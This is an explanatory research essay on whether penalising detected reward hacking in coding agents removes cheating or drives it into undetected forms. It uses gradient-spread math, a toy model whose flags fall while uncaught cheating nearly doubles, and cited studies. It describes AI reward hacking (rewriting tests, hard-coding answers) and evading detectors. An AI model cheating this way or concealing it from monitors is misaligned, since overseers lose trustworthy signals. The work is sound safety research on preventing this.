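# Shared representations between a misbehaviour and its detectable signature

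## The question and the terms it needs

Developers of AI models run automatic checks for misbehaviour, and they can use the results in training by lowering a model's score whenever a check flags it. A check of this kind, or detector, is any process that scores a model's behaviour as misbehaviour. It may be a few lines of code, a language model acting as a judge, or a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. In realistic settings, detectors miss some cases, so training penalizes only the misbehaviour they flag. It is unclear what happens to the rest. It may fade along with the penalized misbehaviour, or it may persist or grow because it is now the only misbehaviour that still raises the model's score.

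A coding agent is a language model that writes and runs programs. Suppose a developer gives one a programming problem and a file of tests, and rewards it when its program passes them. The agent can earn the reward by solving the problem, but it can also rewrite the tests so that anything passes, or leave the tests unchanged and submit a program that only returns a stored list of the expected answers. Both shortcuts are reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) presents a set of programming problems in which agents can easily take either shortcut.

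Now suppose the detector compares the test file before and after each run and flags any change. It catches every run with rewritten tests (a caught case) but no run with stored answers (an uncaught case). The developer subtracts a fixed penalty from the reward of each flagged run and leaves other rewards unchanged. The catch rate, or true positive rate, is the share of all cheating that the detector flags.

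How much a file comparison misses depends on the task. In the arithmetic puzzles of *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa and colleagues, 2026), a wrong answer can score full marks only if the agent edits a file, so the comparison misses nothing. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same puzzles and deliberately gives the detector a blind spot. The detector flags an agent that swaps the test for one that always passes, but ignores one that deletes the rule against using a number twice or replaces the puzzle with an easier one. Ward and colleagues also require that whether a cheat is detectable depend on something the model can learn. If a detector missed cheats purely at random, the agent would have no uncaught kind of cheating to move to.

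### Removal and concealment

Suppose that in 100 runs before training, the agent makes an honest attempt in 60, rewrites the tests in 30 and stores the answers in 10. The detector catches 30 of the 40 dishonest runs, a catch rate of 75 per cent. After training with the penalty, the detector flags no runs.

Very different agents could produce that result. The agent may have given up stored answers as well, leaving cheating of both kinds close to zero. This is removal, in which the misbehaviour falls in both caught and uncaught cases. Or the agent may now store answers in 40 runs out of 100. This is concealment, in which the misbehaviour continues in forms the detector misses. In a middle case, stored answers stay at 10 runs. Cheating is down by three quarters, but the detector catches none of what is left, so this is a milder form of concealment.

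"Concealment" does not imply intent here. Training that rewards unflagged cheating and penalizes flagged cheating can produce an agent that cheats only in unflagged ways, even if the agent has no internal representation of the detector.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, argued in 2022 that optimizing against a detector of bad thoughts produces both better thoughts and bad thoughts that are harder to detect. Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, quotes this and agrees with it for language models trained in the straightforward way. The blogger williawa (2026), in *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems*, also accepts it but argues that the two effects can proceed at very different rates, so a method may be worth using if it removes a lot of misbehaviour relative to the detectability it destroys.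 The disagreement is therefore mostly about the ratio of misbehaviour removed to detectability lost, and what determines that ratio.

One hypothesis is that the ratio depends on how much internal processing the caught and uncaught cases share. Suppose the agent rewrites tests and stores answers because of the same internal pattern, such as a representation that only passing the tests matters. A penalty on rewritten tests that weakens this pattern should then make stored answers rarer too. But a detector responds to a particular property of the text or the internal activity, called the signature, and the agent may be able to stop showing the signature without giving up the misbehaviour. If it can, the signature is separable, and penalising it can teach the agent to drop the signature and keep cheating.

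Both conditions can hold at once for the coding agent. A changed test file is about as separable as a signature can be, since the agent can cheat without touching the file. Yet cheating by changing the file and cheating in other ways may share most of their internal causes. The hypothesis predicts that this sharing favours removal, but does not by itself determine which influence is stronger.

### Features, directions and probes

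A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, its state is a long list of numbers called activations. One can treat this list as a point in activation space, which has one dimension for each number. A direction in this space is a fixed proportion in which the numbers change together.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses cats as an example. Texts about different cats all produce points far along a "furriness" direction and a "pointy-earedness" direction, so the points lie close together. A point's distance along a direction measures how strongly the model registers the corresponding property. Each point has a position along thousands of such directions.

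A feature is a pattern of internal activity, often a direction in activation space, that stands for something and affects behaviour. Researchers can test the effect on behaviour by artificially increasing activity along the direction and checking whether the output changes. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) uses the word more loosely, for any concept or relation that researchers try to measure or manipulate inside a model.

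Their survey also gives a reason to be careful with the "often". The strong form of the linear representation hypothesis holds that every feature a network uses is a direction, but there are counterexamples, such as models that arrange the days of the week around a circle. The weak form holds only that some features are directions, which is hard to refute but gives little to rely on. Evidence for one feature in one layer of one model does not carry over to other features or models, so researchers have to test whether "is cheating" is a single direction in a given coding agent rather than assume it.

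A shared feature is active in both caught and uncaught cases, while a private feature is active in only one. For the coding agent, a plausible shared feature would represent that the tests can be passed without solving the task. A feature representing how to overwrite the test file would be private to the caught case, and one representing which outputs the tests expect would be private to the uncaught case. These examples are guesses about what one might find.

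To look for a feature, researchers often train a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. They collect runs that they have already labelled as cheating or honest, record the activations $h$ at some layer, and fit a direction $w$ and an offset $b$ so that

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

comes out near 1 for cheating and near 0 for honest work. The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. This is a linear probe, since it only measures how far $h$ lies along one direction.

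An accurate probe shows that information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of information left over from earlier processing that later layers never use. Probes began as tools for diagnosing frozen models, as *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) recounts, and developers have since turned them into working safety monitors. The caveat is modest for diagnosis but matters much more once a probe's output is used in training. If the probe reads leftover information that plays no part in the cheating, the model can lose that information and cheat as well as before.

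A detector can also read a model's chain of thought, the intermediate steps that current models write out to solve long problems. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, notes that standard architectures cannot carry out long sequences of reasoning without a chain of thought, so an agent that works its way towards rewriting the tests may well write down the plan first. The brief also warns that monitoring the text fails for harms that need no complex reasoning, and storing a handful of expected answers might need very little reasoning.

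### How training changes the model

A model's parameters are the billions of adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour. For any output, one can calculate the gradient, the direction in which to change the parameters to make that output more likely. A gradient update takes a small step in that direction, or in the opposite direction to make the output less likely. Because all the model's behaviour comes from the same parameters, a step that makes rewritten tests less likely will usually also change the probability of stored answers. Spread is the change that training on one case causes in behaviour on another. Its size and sign depend on how closely the gradients for the two cases align.

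In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies finished texts and each update makes them more likely. In reinforcement learning the model produces its own outputs, something scores them, and the updates follow the scores. The model in training is called the policy. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, breaks the update into two factors:

$$\Delta\theta \propto A \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

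Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the model gives output $y$ to task $x$. The gradient term is the direction that makes $y$ more likely. The advantage $A$ is how much better $y$ scored than the average.

Suppose the coding agent earns 1 for passing the tests and loses 1 if its run is flagged. It tries one problem four times. An honest solution scores 1, an honest failure scores 0, a flagged run with rewritten tests scores 0, and an unflagged run with stored answers scores 1. The average is 0.5, so the update makes the honest solution more likely and the rewritten tests less likely, as the developer wanted. It also makes the stored answers more likely, with the same weight as the honest solution. Stored answers will decline only if the indirect effect of the updates from the other runs outweighs this direct reward.

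Williawa argues that with an accurate detector the direct reward is rare, at least early on. If a good probe flags 16 of 32 runs, nearly all of the other 16 are runs in which the model did not cheat. Reinforcement learning selects among behaviours that the model already shows, so most of what it reinforces is honest work. Even so, Byrnes explains, if the model hits on an undetected way of cheating by chance, training makes it more frequent, although nothing in the reward creates one from scratch. Half-formed versions that earn a little extra reward can also lead there step by step. Byrnes is discussing a brain-like design, but the point holds for the coding agent too.

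The running example supports williawa's argument less well than a near-perfect probe would. Of the 70 unflagged runs, 10 are cheats, or one in seven. If half of the 60 honest attempts fail, only 30 earn a reward, while all 10 cheats earn one by using stored answers, so one in four rewarded runs is a cheat. This share is higher on hard tasks, where honest attempts fail more often and the cheats still pass.

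All of this assumes that the detector only contributes a number to the reward. If the detector is a probe, a developer can also compute gradients through it, so that each update directly adjusts the parameters to lower the probe's output. Williawa expects this to go badly, because shifting the activations slightly off the one direction that the probe measures is much easier than removing a complicated behaviour, and gradient descent will tend to find the easier change.

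Training is on-policy when the model learns from its own fresh outputs, and off-policy when it learns from outputs written beforehand by people, another model or a much earlier version of itself. The textbook's appendix, *Definitions*, notes that many researchers use "on-policy" more loosely, for outputs from roughly the current version. The difference matters for concealment because an on-policy agent can happen to find a new cheat that goes undetected and be rewarded for it, whereas off-policy training can reinforce only what is already in the data.

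Many training set-ups also include a KL penalty, which is separate from the penalty for flagged behaviour. It keeps the model's outputs close to those of a frozen reference model, usually a copy from before reinforcement learning began. As Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, writes it, the reward becomes

$$r - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where the KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much more likely the trained model makes its own outputs, on average and on a logarithmic scale, than the reference model would. The developer sets the strength with $\beta$. A style of cheating that the reference model almost never shows is therefore expensive to adopt. If the reference model already stores answers fairly often, the KL penalty offers little protection. Developers also leave it out of many recent recipes: Lambert lists GLM-5 and Kimi K3, two large Chinese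 models, among those trained without one.

### A detector that generalizes and an update that generalizes

A detector generalizes if it flags kinds of cheating that its builders did not design it for or train it on. An update generalizes if training on flagged cheating changes how often the agent cheats in unflagged ways. People use "generalization" for both, so it is easy to mistake evidence for one as evidence for the other.

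To measure detector generalization, a researcher runs the detector on new kinds of cheating without changing the agent. To measure update generalization, the researcher trains the agent with the penalty and then counts the cheats that the detector misses. Finding those cheats requires another method, such as human review, extra tests that the agent never saw, or a held-out detector, which the developer keeps out of training and uses only to check the result.

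The file comparison does not generalize to stored answers, because storing answers never alters the test file. Penalizing rewritten tests might still make stored answers rarer, if the same features drive both. Conversely, a judge model might detect a dozen kinds of cheating that nobody described to it, but training on its verdicts might leave another kind unchanged or make it more common.

Work on lie detectors often concerns the detector itself. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog discusses whether a detector built from one type of lie works on another, and whether detectors may learn the wrong features when their training examples are off-policy lies. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) instead examines the training update, and when training with such a detector produces an honest model or one that evades detection. *Should We Train Against (CoT)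 Monitors?* (2026) also separates these concerns, listing insufficient detector robustness apart from training that fails to produce good behaviour in general.

Better detectors help because the update does not have to spread to the kinds of cheating they cover. But a catch rate measured before training describes the mix of cheats the agent produced at that time. If the coding agent switches entirely to stored answers, which the detector misses, the same detector's catch rate falls from 75 per cent to zero.

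## What one update on a caught case does to an uncaught case

### The inner-product rule

For a small enough update, a short calculation gives the direction and size of the spread from rewritten tests to stored answers.

Write $f(B)$ for the model's score on case B, for example the log-probability of a run with stored answers. A training step on a different case, A, moves the parameters $\theta$ along A's gradient:

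$$\Delta\theta = \eta \, s \, \nabla f(A)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size and $s$ is the training signal, positive if training rewards A and negative if it penalizes A. Over a short distance, a smooth function changes by roughly its gradient times the distance moved, so the score on B changes by

$$\Delta f(B) \approx \nabla f(B) \cdot \Delta\theta = \eta \, s \, \nabla f(A) \cdot \nabla f(B)$$

The dot stands for the inner product, which multiplies the two gradients parameter by parameter and adds up the results. The approximation's error shrinks with the square of $\eta$, so halving the step cuts it to about a quarter.

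A parameter contributes to the spread only if both scores depend on it. The inner product also equals the lengths of the two gradients times the cosine of the angle between them. If the gradients point in similar directions, penalizing A also lowers the score on B. If they are at right angles, the score on B does not change, and if they point in opposing directions, penalizing A makes B more likely.

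In a model whose score is a weighted sum of features, $f = w \cdot x$, the gradient with respect to the weights $w$ is the feature vector $x$. An update on case A therefore changes the score of case B in proportion to $x_A \cdot x_B$, so only features active in both cases contribute. In a deep network, training also changes the layers that compute the features, so the overlap at any one layer is only part of the inner product of the two cases' gradients.

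### Kernels, stiffness and influence

Researchers have arrived at this rule in several ways. In *Neural Tangent Kernel*, Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) gave that name to the function that takes two inputs and returns the inner product of the network's gradients on them. They proved that for infinitely wide networks this kernel stays constant during training, so its initial value determines the whole course of learning. In networks of ordinary width, the kernel changes as the parameters do.

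In *Stiffness*, Fort, Nowak and colleagues (2019) used the same quantity to study generalization. Two examples are "stiff" if a small step that reduces the error on one also reduces the error on the other. They trained a network to sort photographs into 100 categories, which the dataset's makers had arranged in groups of five related ones. Stiffness was highest within a category. It was also above average between categories in the same group, although training had never used the groups. This somewhat supports the idea that two kinds of cheating could have aligned gradients without anyone labelling them as related.

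In the same experiments, however, stiffness fell towards zero even within a category as the networks began to overfit. Fort and colleagues suggest that the networks were by then learning increasingly specific details, so an improvement on one example no longer carried over to others. An agent that has seen the same flagged runs many times might similarly learn to avoid those particular runs.

The rule can also be used to trace a prediction back to the training examples that influenced it. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) introduced a method for this, TracIn, in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*. TracIn multiplies the step size by the inner product at every step that used a given training example, and adds up the results. They checked the approximation on a classifier of handwritten digits. Across individual steps and 100 test images, the predicted and actual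 changes in error had a very good correlation of 0.978, though the network had only 240,000 parameters.

Using TracIn on a long training run requires shortcuts. Its practical version computes gradients only at saved checkpoints, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists as a possible source of inaccuracy. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) points out that the idealized version makes the unrealistic assumption that training updates on one example at a time, without momentum (carry-over from earlier steps).

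### What changes with language models

A language model outputs a probability for every possible next token, or word fragment, so a single score is no longer enough. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, split the effect of one step into three factors. In slightly simplified notation, the change in the model's log-probabilities on B after a step on A is

$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid B) \approx -\eta \, N(B) \, K(B, A) \, G(A)$$

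The factor $G(A)$ is the change that training requires on A, such as the gap between the current prediction and the target. The kernel $K(B, A)$ transfers that change to B, and $N(B)$ adjusts the result because the probabilities on B must sum to one.

Ren and Sutherland trained small language models with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely and the rejected one less likely. They tracked rephrasings of both answers that were not in the training data. Rephrasings of the rejected answer lost probability faster than rephrasings of the preferred one, so the penalty did spread beyond the trained wording. But rewritten tests and stored answers have much less in common on the surface than an answer and its rephrasing, so this result leaves open how far a penalty on one would spread to the other.

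*Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) derives the corresponding rule for reinforcement learning, where the model's own runs replace fixed examples and each run counts in proportion to its reward. It also splits the kernel into two parts. The representation part is the inner product of the model's final-layer features on the two texts. The gradient part measures how similarly those features respond to changes in the rest of the network.

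The final-layer features of two different texts are often similar. The average cosine similarity between distinct samples was 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B, though the Qwen values varied widely and went as low as 0.04. High similarity between caught and uncaught cheating is therefore weak evidence of a shared cheating feature, unless it is clearly higher than the similarity of either to honest work.

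The representation part is also imprecise, because it mostly makes the same token more or less likely in every context. Penalizing a run that overwrites a test file would make that run's tokens less likely elsewhere, but a program that returns stored answers consists largely of other tokens. If the penalty also reduces the second behaviour as another instance of the same thing, most of that reduction probably has to come from the gradient part or from similar sentences in the chain of thought.

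Computing these kernels in full for a large model takes a lot of compute and memory. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which studies models that refuse harmless requests, uses Ren and Sutherland's formula to measure how training on one prompt affects another. To save memory, it applies the formula only to the first token of the response, and approximates even that. The first token often determines whether a model refuses, but whether a program cheats can depend on hundreds of tokens. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the framework to GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that compares several runs on the same task. In GRPO, the effective step size varies from token to token, and the training texts change at every iteration.

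### A toy model with one shared feature

Three features are enough to show how a penalty can lower or raise uncaught cheating. A caught cheat has the feature values $(a, b, 0)$ and an uncaught cheat has $(a, 0, b)$. They share the first feature, which has strength $a$, and each also has a private feature of strength $b$. The model's score for each cheat, relative to honest work, is a weighted sum of its features.

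Of the cheats that the model samples, a share $c$ is caught. Each caught cheat earns $P$ less than honest work, and each uncaught cheat earns $r$ more. One step of size $\eta$ changes the weights by

$$\Delta w = \eta \left[ -cP\,(a, b, 0) + (1-c)\,r\,(a, 0, b) \right]$$

Taking the inner product with $(a, 0, b)$ gives the change in the uncaught cheating score:

$$\Delta f_{\text{uncaught}} = \eta \left[ -cPa^2 + (1-c)\,r\,(a^2 + b^2) \right]$$

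The term $-cPa^2$ is the effect on uncaught cheats of penalising caught ones. Its size grows with the catch rate $c$, the penalty $P$ and the square of the shared feature's strength $a$. The strength $b$ is absent because weakening the feature for overwriting files doesn't affect a cheat that never uses it. The term $(1-c)\,r\,(a^2+b^2)$ is the direct reward for uncaught cheats. It includes $a^2$ as well as $b^2$ because uncaught cheats also use the shared feature, so rewarding them strengthens it. The penalty counteracts the reward's effect on the shared feature, but not its effect on the uncaught cheat's private feature.

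Suppose the detector catches 80 per cent of cheats and $P = r = 1$. If the shared and private features are equally strong, with $a^2 = b^2 = 1$, the spread contributes $-0.8$ and the direct reward $+0.4$. The uncaught score changes by $-0.4\eta$, so uncaught cheating becomes less likely relative to honest work. If the shared feature is weak, with $a^2 = 0.1$ and $b^2 = 1$, then at the same detection rate the spread contributes $-0.08$ and the direct reward $+0.22$, so the uncaught score rises by $0.14\eta$.

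The same step lowers the caught score by $1.4\eta$ with the strong shared feature and by $0.86\eta$ with the weak one. A developer who watches only the flags would see cheating decline in both settings.

Rearranging the formula gives the condition for uncaught cheating to fall:

$$\frac{a^2}{a^2 + b^2} > \frac{(1-c)\,r}{cP}$$

The left side is the overlap between the two feature vectors, measured by their cosine. At a catch rate of 80 per cent, with $P = r$, the overlap has to exceed 0.25 for uncaught cheating to fall. The overlap is 0.5 with the strong shared feature and 0.09 with the weak one. Raising the catch rate to 95 per cent lowers the threshold to about 0.05, so uncaught cheating would fall even with the weak feature. At 50 per cent the threshold is 1, and no amount of sharing is enough. Even if the two kinds of cheat were identical inside the model, training would discourage them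 only if cheating did worse than honest work on average.

A larger penalty can make up for a small overlap. With the weak shared feature and a catch rate of 80 per cent, the uncaught score falls once $P$ exceeds 2.75. In the toy model, a developer can always set the penalty high enough to lower the uncaught score, as long as the shared feature is present at all.

The size of $P$ also depends on the average reward for honest work. The coding agent's detector catches 75 per cent of cheats, passing the tests earns 1, and a flag subtracts 1. If half of honest attempts succeed, honest work earns 0.5 on average, a flagged cheat earns 0 and an unflagged cheat earns 1. Then $P = r = 0.5$, and the overlap has to exceed one third. On harder problems, where one honest attempt in five succeeds, $P$ falls to 0.2 and $r$ rises to 0.8. The threshold rises to 1.33, which no overlap can reach. Doubling the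 penalty for a flag would lower the threshold to 0.22.

### What the toy model leaves out

#### Changing probabilities

Scores in the toy model are relative to honest work, so uncaught cheating can become more frequent even when its score falls. Probabilities must sum to one, and as caught cheats become rarer, the other behaviours together take up the probability they lose. In the case with the strong shared feature, the uncaught score falls by $0.4\eta$. If the agent cheats in 40 per cent of its runs, the average score change over all runs is $-0.48\eta$. The uncaught score falls by less than this average, so uncaught cheats become slightly more frequent, although honest work gains more. With these score changes, uncaught cheating becomes less frequent only if the agent starts out cheating in less than a third of its runs.

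The required overlap also depends on the baseline. Standard algorithms compare each run with the average of all runs, not just the honest ones. In the coding example, where half of honest attempts succeed, flagged runs lower this average from 0.5 to 0.4, which makes uncaught cheats look better by comparison. The overlap then has to exceed one half rather than one third.

Ren and Sutherland describe a further complication called the squeezing effect. When training lowers the probability of one output, most of the lost probability goes to whichever other output was already the most likely. They prove this for a simple classifier and find the same pattern in language models. In their DPO runs, nearly all the answers they tracked lost probability, even the preferred ones, while the log-probability of the models' own top choices rose from −113 to −63. The effect is strongest when the penalized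 output was already unlikely, so it should be milder in on-policy training, which penalizes outputs that the model tends to produce.

The effect of penalising rewritten tests would depend largely on what the coding agent is most likely to do instead. That is probably honest work on an easy problem, but it could be storing the answers on a hard one. In that case, the penalty might make the uncaught cheat more likely, whatever features the two cheats share. This is also a reason to doubt that a very large penalty is as safe as it appears in the toy model.

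The catch rate $c$ moves as well, since a successful penalty leaves fewer caught cheats for the next step.

#### Nonlinear features

In the toy model, training changes only the weights on the features, but in a real network it also changes the features, so $a$ and $b$ don't stay constant. Fort and colleagues saw this in their image classifiers, where stiffness between categories was absent at the start, grew as the network learned, and vanished with overfitting. An overlap measured before training is reliable for the first steps and becomes less reliable as training continues.

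#### Optimizers that rescale gradients

The inner-product rule assumes that the parameters move exactly along the gradient. Garima and colleagues note that the formula has to change for optimizers such as Adam, the usual choice for language models. Adam divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of how large that parameter's gradients have been. On the first step, every parameter therefore moves by the same amount, whether its gradient is large or small.

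In the toy model with $P = r = 1$ and a catch rate of 80 per cent, plain gradient descent pushes the shared weight down strongly and the uncaught cheat's private weight up weakly. Adam's first step moves both weights by the same amount, $\eta$, so the uncaught score changes by $\eta(b - a)$. With $a = b = 1$, this change is zero, compared with $-0.4\eta$ under plain gradient descent. The effect would be less clean for a real feature, which involves many parameters, but under Adam the plain inner product can give even the wrong sign for the spread.

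### Measuring spread from behaviour

Some of these difficulties disappear if one measures the change in behaviour directly. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that an equation from evolutionary biology, the Price equation, describes how any trait changes during training. Let $s$ be the amount of the trait in a run, for instance 1 for an uncaught cheat and 0 for anything else, and let $\omega$ be the run's probability after the update divided by its probability before. The average level $T$ of the trait then changes by

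$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

So a trait becomes more common if the update favours the runs that have it, whether or not the reward refers to the trait. The equation holds exactly for any step size and any optimizer, but it requires $\omega$, which is known only after the update. Soubki and colleagues therefore describe it as a way to account for changes rather than to forecast them. The gradient rule can forecast changes, but only approximately.

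The researchers tested the equation on a small Qwen model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions, each with a hint from the user. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. When the hints in training were right at least half the time, the model later followed almost every wrong hint in the test. When they were right 25 per cent of the time or less, wrong hints had almost no effect. The equation matched the measured changes to within 0.033. In a second experiment, the researchers tracked 15 internal features of another Qwen model while it trained on word problems, and the predicted and measured changes had a correlation of 0.98.

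For internal features, the full equation has another term for changes in how strongly the same text activates the feature. A probe's average reading can therefore fall either because the model cheats less or because the same cheating now activates the feature less strongly. Soubki and colleagues kept this term at zero by freezing the layers up to the one they measured, so their results concern only the first possibility. They also suggest subtracting a penalty for an unwanted trait from the reward, but did not try it.

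Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, describes a related framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework is meant to help developers identify the pressures behind misaligned traits and design interventions that address those pressures.

The most direct evidence on cheating comes from *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026), a study of 325 reinforcement learning runs on programming problems. The runs had two loopholes close to the coding agent's. In one set of runs the model could supply its own test function, and in the other it could hard-code the outputs of the example tests. Deng and colleagues then built a simulator that estimates how reinforcing a hack on one problem changes the rate of hacking on every other problem.

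The simulator has the same mathematical form as the gradient rule. It gives each combination of problem and behaviour a "sender" vector and a "receiver" vector, and the inner product of one problem's sender with another's receiver determines how the first problem influences the second. But it learns these vectors from observed behaviour, without computing the model's gradients. It also allows one problem to affect another more than the reverse, whereas a gradient inner product is the same in both directions.

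Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then used it to predict the step at which half of a 4-billion-parameter model's attempts would be hacks. The typical error across eight new training set-ups was 11 per cent, compared with 24 per cent when they used five real runs of each set-up to predict the others. Influence between problems therefore seems regular enough to learn from a small model and apply to a larger one.

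The initial amount of hacking was a poor predictor of later hacking. In the runs with visible example tests, plain hard-coding was at first much rarer than programs that merely happened to pass the examples, yet it eventually dominated. The three problems that most influenced others all involved hard-coding or similar shortcuts. A small uncaught share $1-c$ is therefore less reassuring to a developer with a detector if those few cheats are the kind that spreads.

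SimHack, however, provides only part of the evidence needed for the toy model. Training rewarded successful hacks and never penalized them, and each run contained only one of the two loopholes. The fitted inner products describe how hacking on one problem encourages the same kind of hacking on another. They don't estimate $a^2$ for two different kinds of cheat, such as overwriting tests and hard-coding answers, which determines whether a penalty on one reduces the other.

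## How the effect changes over a whole training run

### The falling catch rate

The one-step formula treats the caught share of cheats, $c$, as fixed. Over many steps it falls. In the toy model, subtracting the change in the uncaught score from the change in the caught score gives

$$\Delta(f_{\text{caught}} - f_{\text{uncaught}}) = -\eta\, b^2 \left[ cP + (1-c)\,r \right]$$

The right side is always negative, so caught cheats become less likely relative to uncaught ones at every step. The shared feature's strength $a$ drops out because the feature changes both scores by the same amount. Even a strong shared feature therefore doesn't help maintain the detector's catch rate.

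As $c$ falls, the penalty has fewer cheats to act on and the reward for uncaught cheats counts for more. Setting the one-step change in the uncaught score to zero gives the caught share at which the two balance:

$$c^* = \frac{r\,(a^2+b^2)}{P a^2 + r\,(a^2+b^2)}$$

The uncaught score falls when the detector catches more than a fraction $c^*$ of cheats and rises when it catches less. With $a^2 = b^2 = 1$ and $P = r = 1$, this threshold is 2/3. Raising the penalty to $P = 10$ lowers it to 1/6. With the weak shared feature, $a^2 = 0.1$, and $P = 1$, the threshold is 0.92, so the uncaught score rises from the start even if the detector catches 80 per cent of cheats.

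Take an agent that begins with 60 honest attempts, 32 caught cheats and 8 uncaught cheats in every 100 runs, with $a^2 = b^2 = 1$, $P = r = 1$ and steps of size $\eta = 0.01$. The toy model then gives this course, in rounded numbers:

| Step | Catch rate | Honest | Caught | Uncaught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 60 | 32 | 8 |
| 69 | 67% | 74 | 17 | 9 |
| 139 | 50% | 79 | 11 | 11 |
| 208 | 33% | 74 | 9 | 17 |
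| 277 | 20% | 60 | 8 | 32 |

The catch rate reaches the threshold at step 69. By then, the penalty has lowered the ratio of uncaught cheats to honest work by only about 14 per cent, and has slightly raised uncaught cheats as a share of all runs. By step 277, the agent cheats exactly as often as it did at the start, but the detector catches 8 of the 40 cheats, down from 32.

The flags alone would mislead a developer here. They drop from 32 to 9 and then level off, as if training had converged, while uncaught cheating nearly doubles over the last 70 steps. The flags level off because of the shared feature. Rewarding stored answers strengthens that feature, which also sustains the rewriting of tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes tracking misalignment flags across reinforcement learning steps and using them to help decide whether to continue or modify a run. OpenAI also runs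 fixed tests and has AI agents try to provoke misbehaviour, which could detect growth that the flags miss.

With a larger penalty, uncaught cheating falls further before growing back. With $P = 10$, it falls from 8 runs in 100 to 2, and with $P = 100$ to about one run in 450. Removal in the toy model therefore depends on uncaught cheating becoming too rare to sample before the catch rate crosses the threshold. In a training run of 1,000 steps with 512 attempts each, a cheat with a probability of one in 450 would turn up more than a thousand times, whereas one with a probability of one in ten million would have about a 5 per cent chance of turning up at all. In the Price equation that Soubki and colleagues use, a trait that no sampled run shows contributes nothing to the covariance, so the reward can't select for it. Its probability can still change through spread from other cases, which pushes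 it down as long as some caught cheats remain.

The toy model also exaggerates the speed of the rebound. It averages each update over the sampled cheats, whereas in real training the updates from cheating shrink as cheating becomes rarer. Real training therefore follows the same path more slowly, and moves along it about 20 times more slowly when the agent cheats in 2 runs out of 100 than when it cheats in 40. A real run could easily end before uncaught cheating has rebounded.

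Reversals of this general kind occur in trained language models. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies how a judge model's traits pass to a student model through the judge's scores, and tracks how well the training signal aligns with the trait during each run. In one set-up, the alignment went from +0.26 to −0.38 within a run, in all four pairs of runs logged. The student still acquired the trait. In another, the alignment began at −0.10 or −0.18 and reached +0.28 by step 79. One cause was drift. The reward moved a student that was writing numbers towards small ones, where the relation between score and trait had the opposite sign. These experiments had no detector, so they don't test the threshold, but they show that the sign of the alignment at the first step can be a poor guide to the rest of the run.

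### The selection argument

The rebound is an instance of a more general argument, which doesn't mention features at all. It has four premises:

1. The reward depends only on what the agent outputs and whether the detector flags it.
2. Some unflagged cheating earns more than honest work, so the best-paid policy includes undetected cheating.
3. The network is able to represent that policy, which means it can do the uncaught cheat without the caught one.
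4. Training keeps moving towards better-paid policies until it finds the best one.

If all four hold, training ends in undetected cheating, whatever features the two kinds of cheat share. Sharing can only delay it.

The first premise is nearly true by construction when the detector only contributes a number to the reward, although a KL penalty weakens it by also penalising distance from the reference model. The second fails if the detector catches every misbehaviour that would raise the reward, or if honest attempts nearly always succeed. The third corresponds to $b > 0$ in the toy model and seems to hold for rewritten tests and stored answers, which need quite different code. Most of the disagreement is about the fourth.

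Reinforcement learning on language models starts from a pretrained model, tries only what that model already tends to do, and stops after a limited number of steps, so it isn't an exhaustive search. The model's final behaviour therefore depends on the path training takes, and shared features affect that path.

Three papers provide decent evidence for this. *Echo Chamber* (Zhao, Meterez and colleagues, 2025) found that reinforcement learning amplifies behaviours that the model learned in pretraining. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tracked internal features through training and found small, gradual changes, concentrated in late-layer formatting features. Artificially steering those features recovered around 80 per cent of the improvement from reinforcement learning. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) directly manipulates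 the initial probability of a behaviour, for example by first fine-tuning a model to produce a chosen line in a fifth of its outputs, and treats that probability as determining whether reinforcement learning succeeds.

Rewarded behaviours can also die out. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives the dynamics for models trained on automatically checkable tasks, and concludes that training can make a correct strategy less common if it is less general than its rivals. A strategy becomes more common only if it does better than the current average, so an uncaught cheat that works on only a few problems could disappear even though it is rewarded on those. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes a related "rich-get-richer" effect, in which a behaviour that is common at the start is sampled more often and so reinforced more. This favours an agent's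 existing honest habits over a cheat it rarely tries.

But this protects only against cheats that are rare to begin with. The coding agent already stores answers in 8 runs out of 100, so it doesn't need exploration to discover that cheat. Deng and colleagues saw plain hard-coding grow from rare to dominant within their training runs, even though they didn't penalise any other behaviour in a way that would encourage it. The reply is much stronger for elaborate forms of concealment that the starting model almost never produces.

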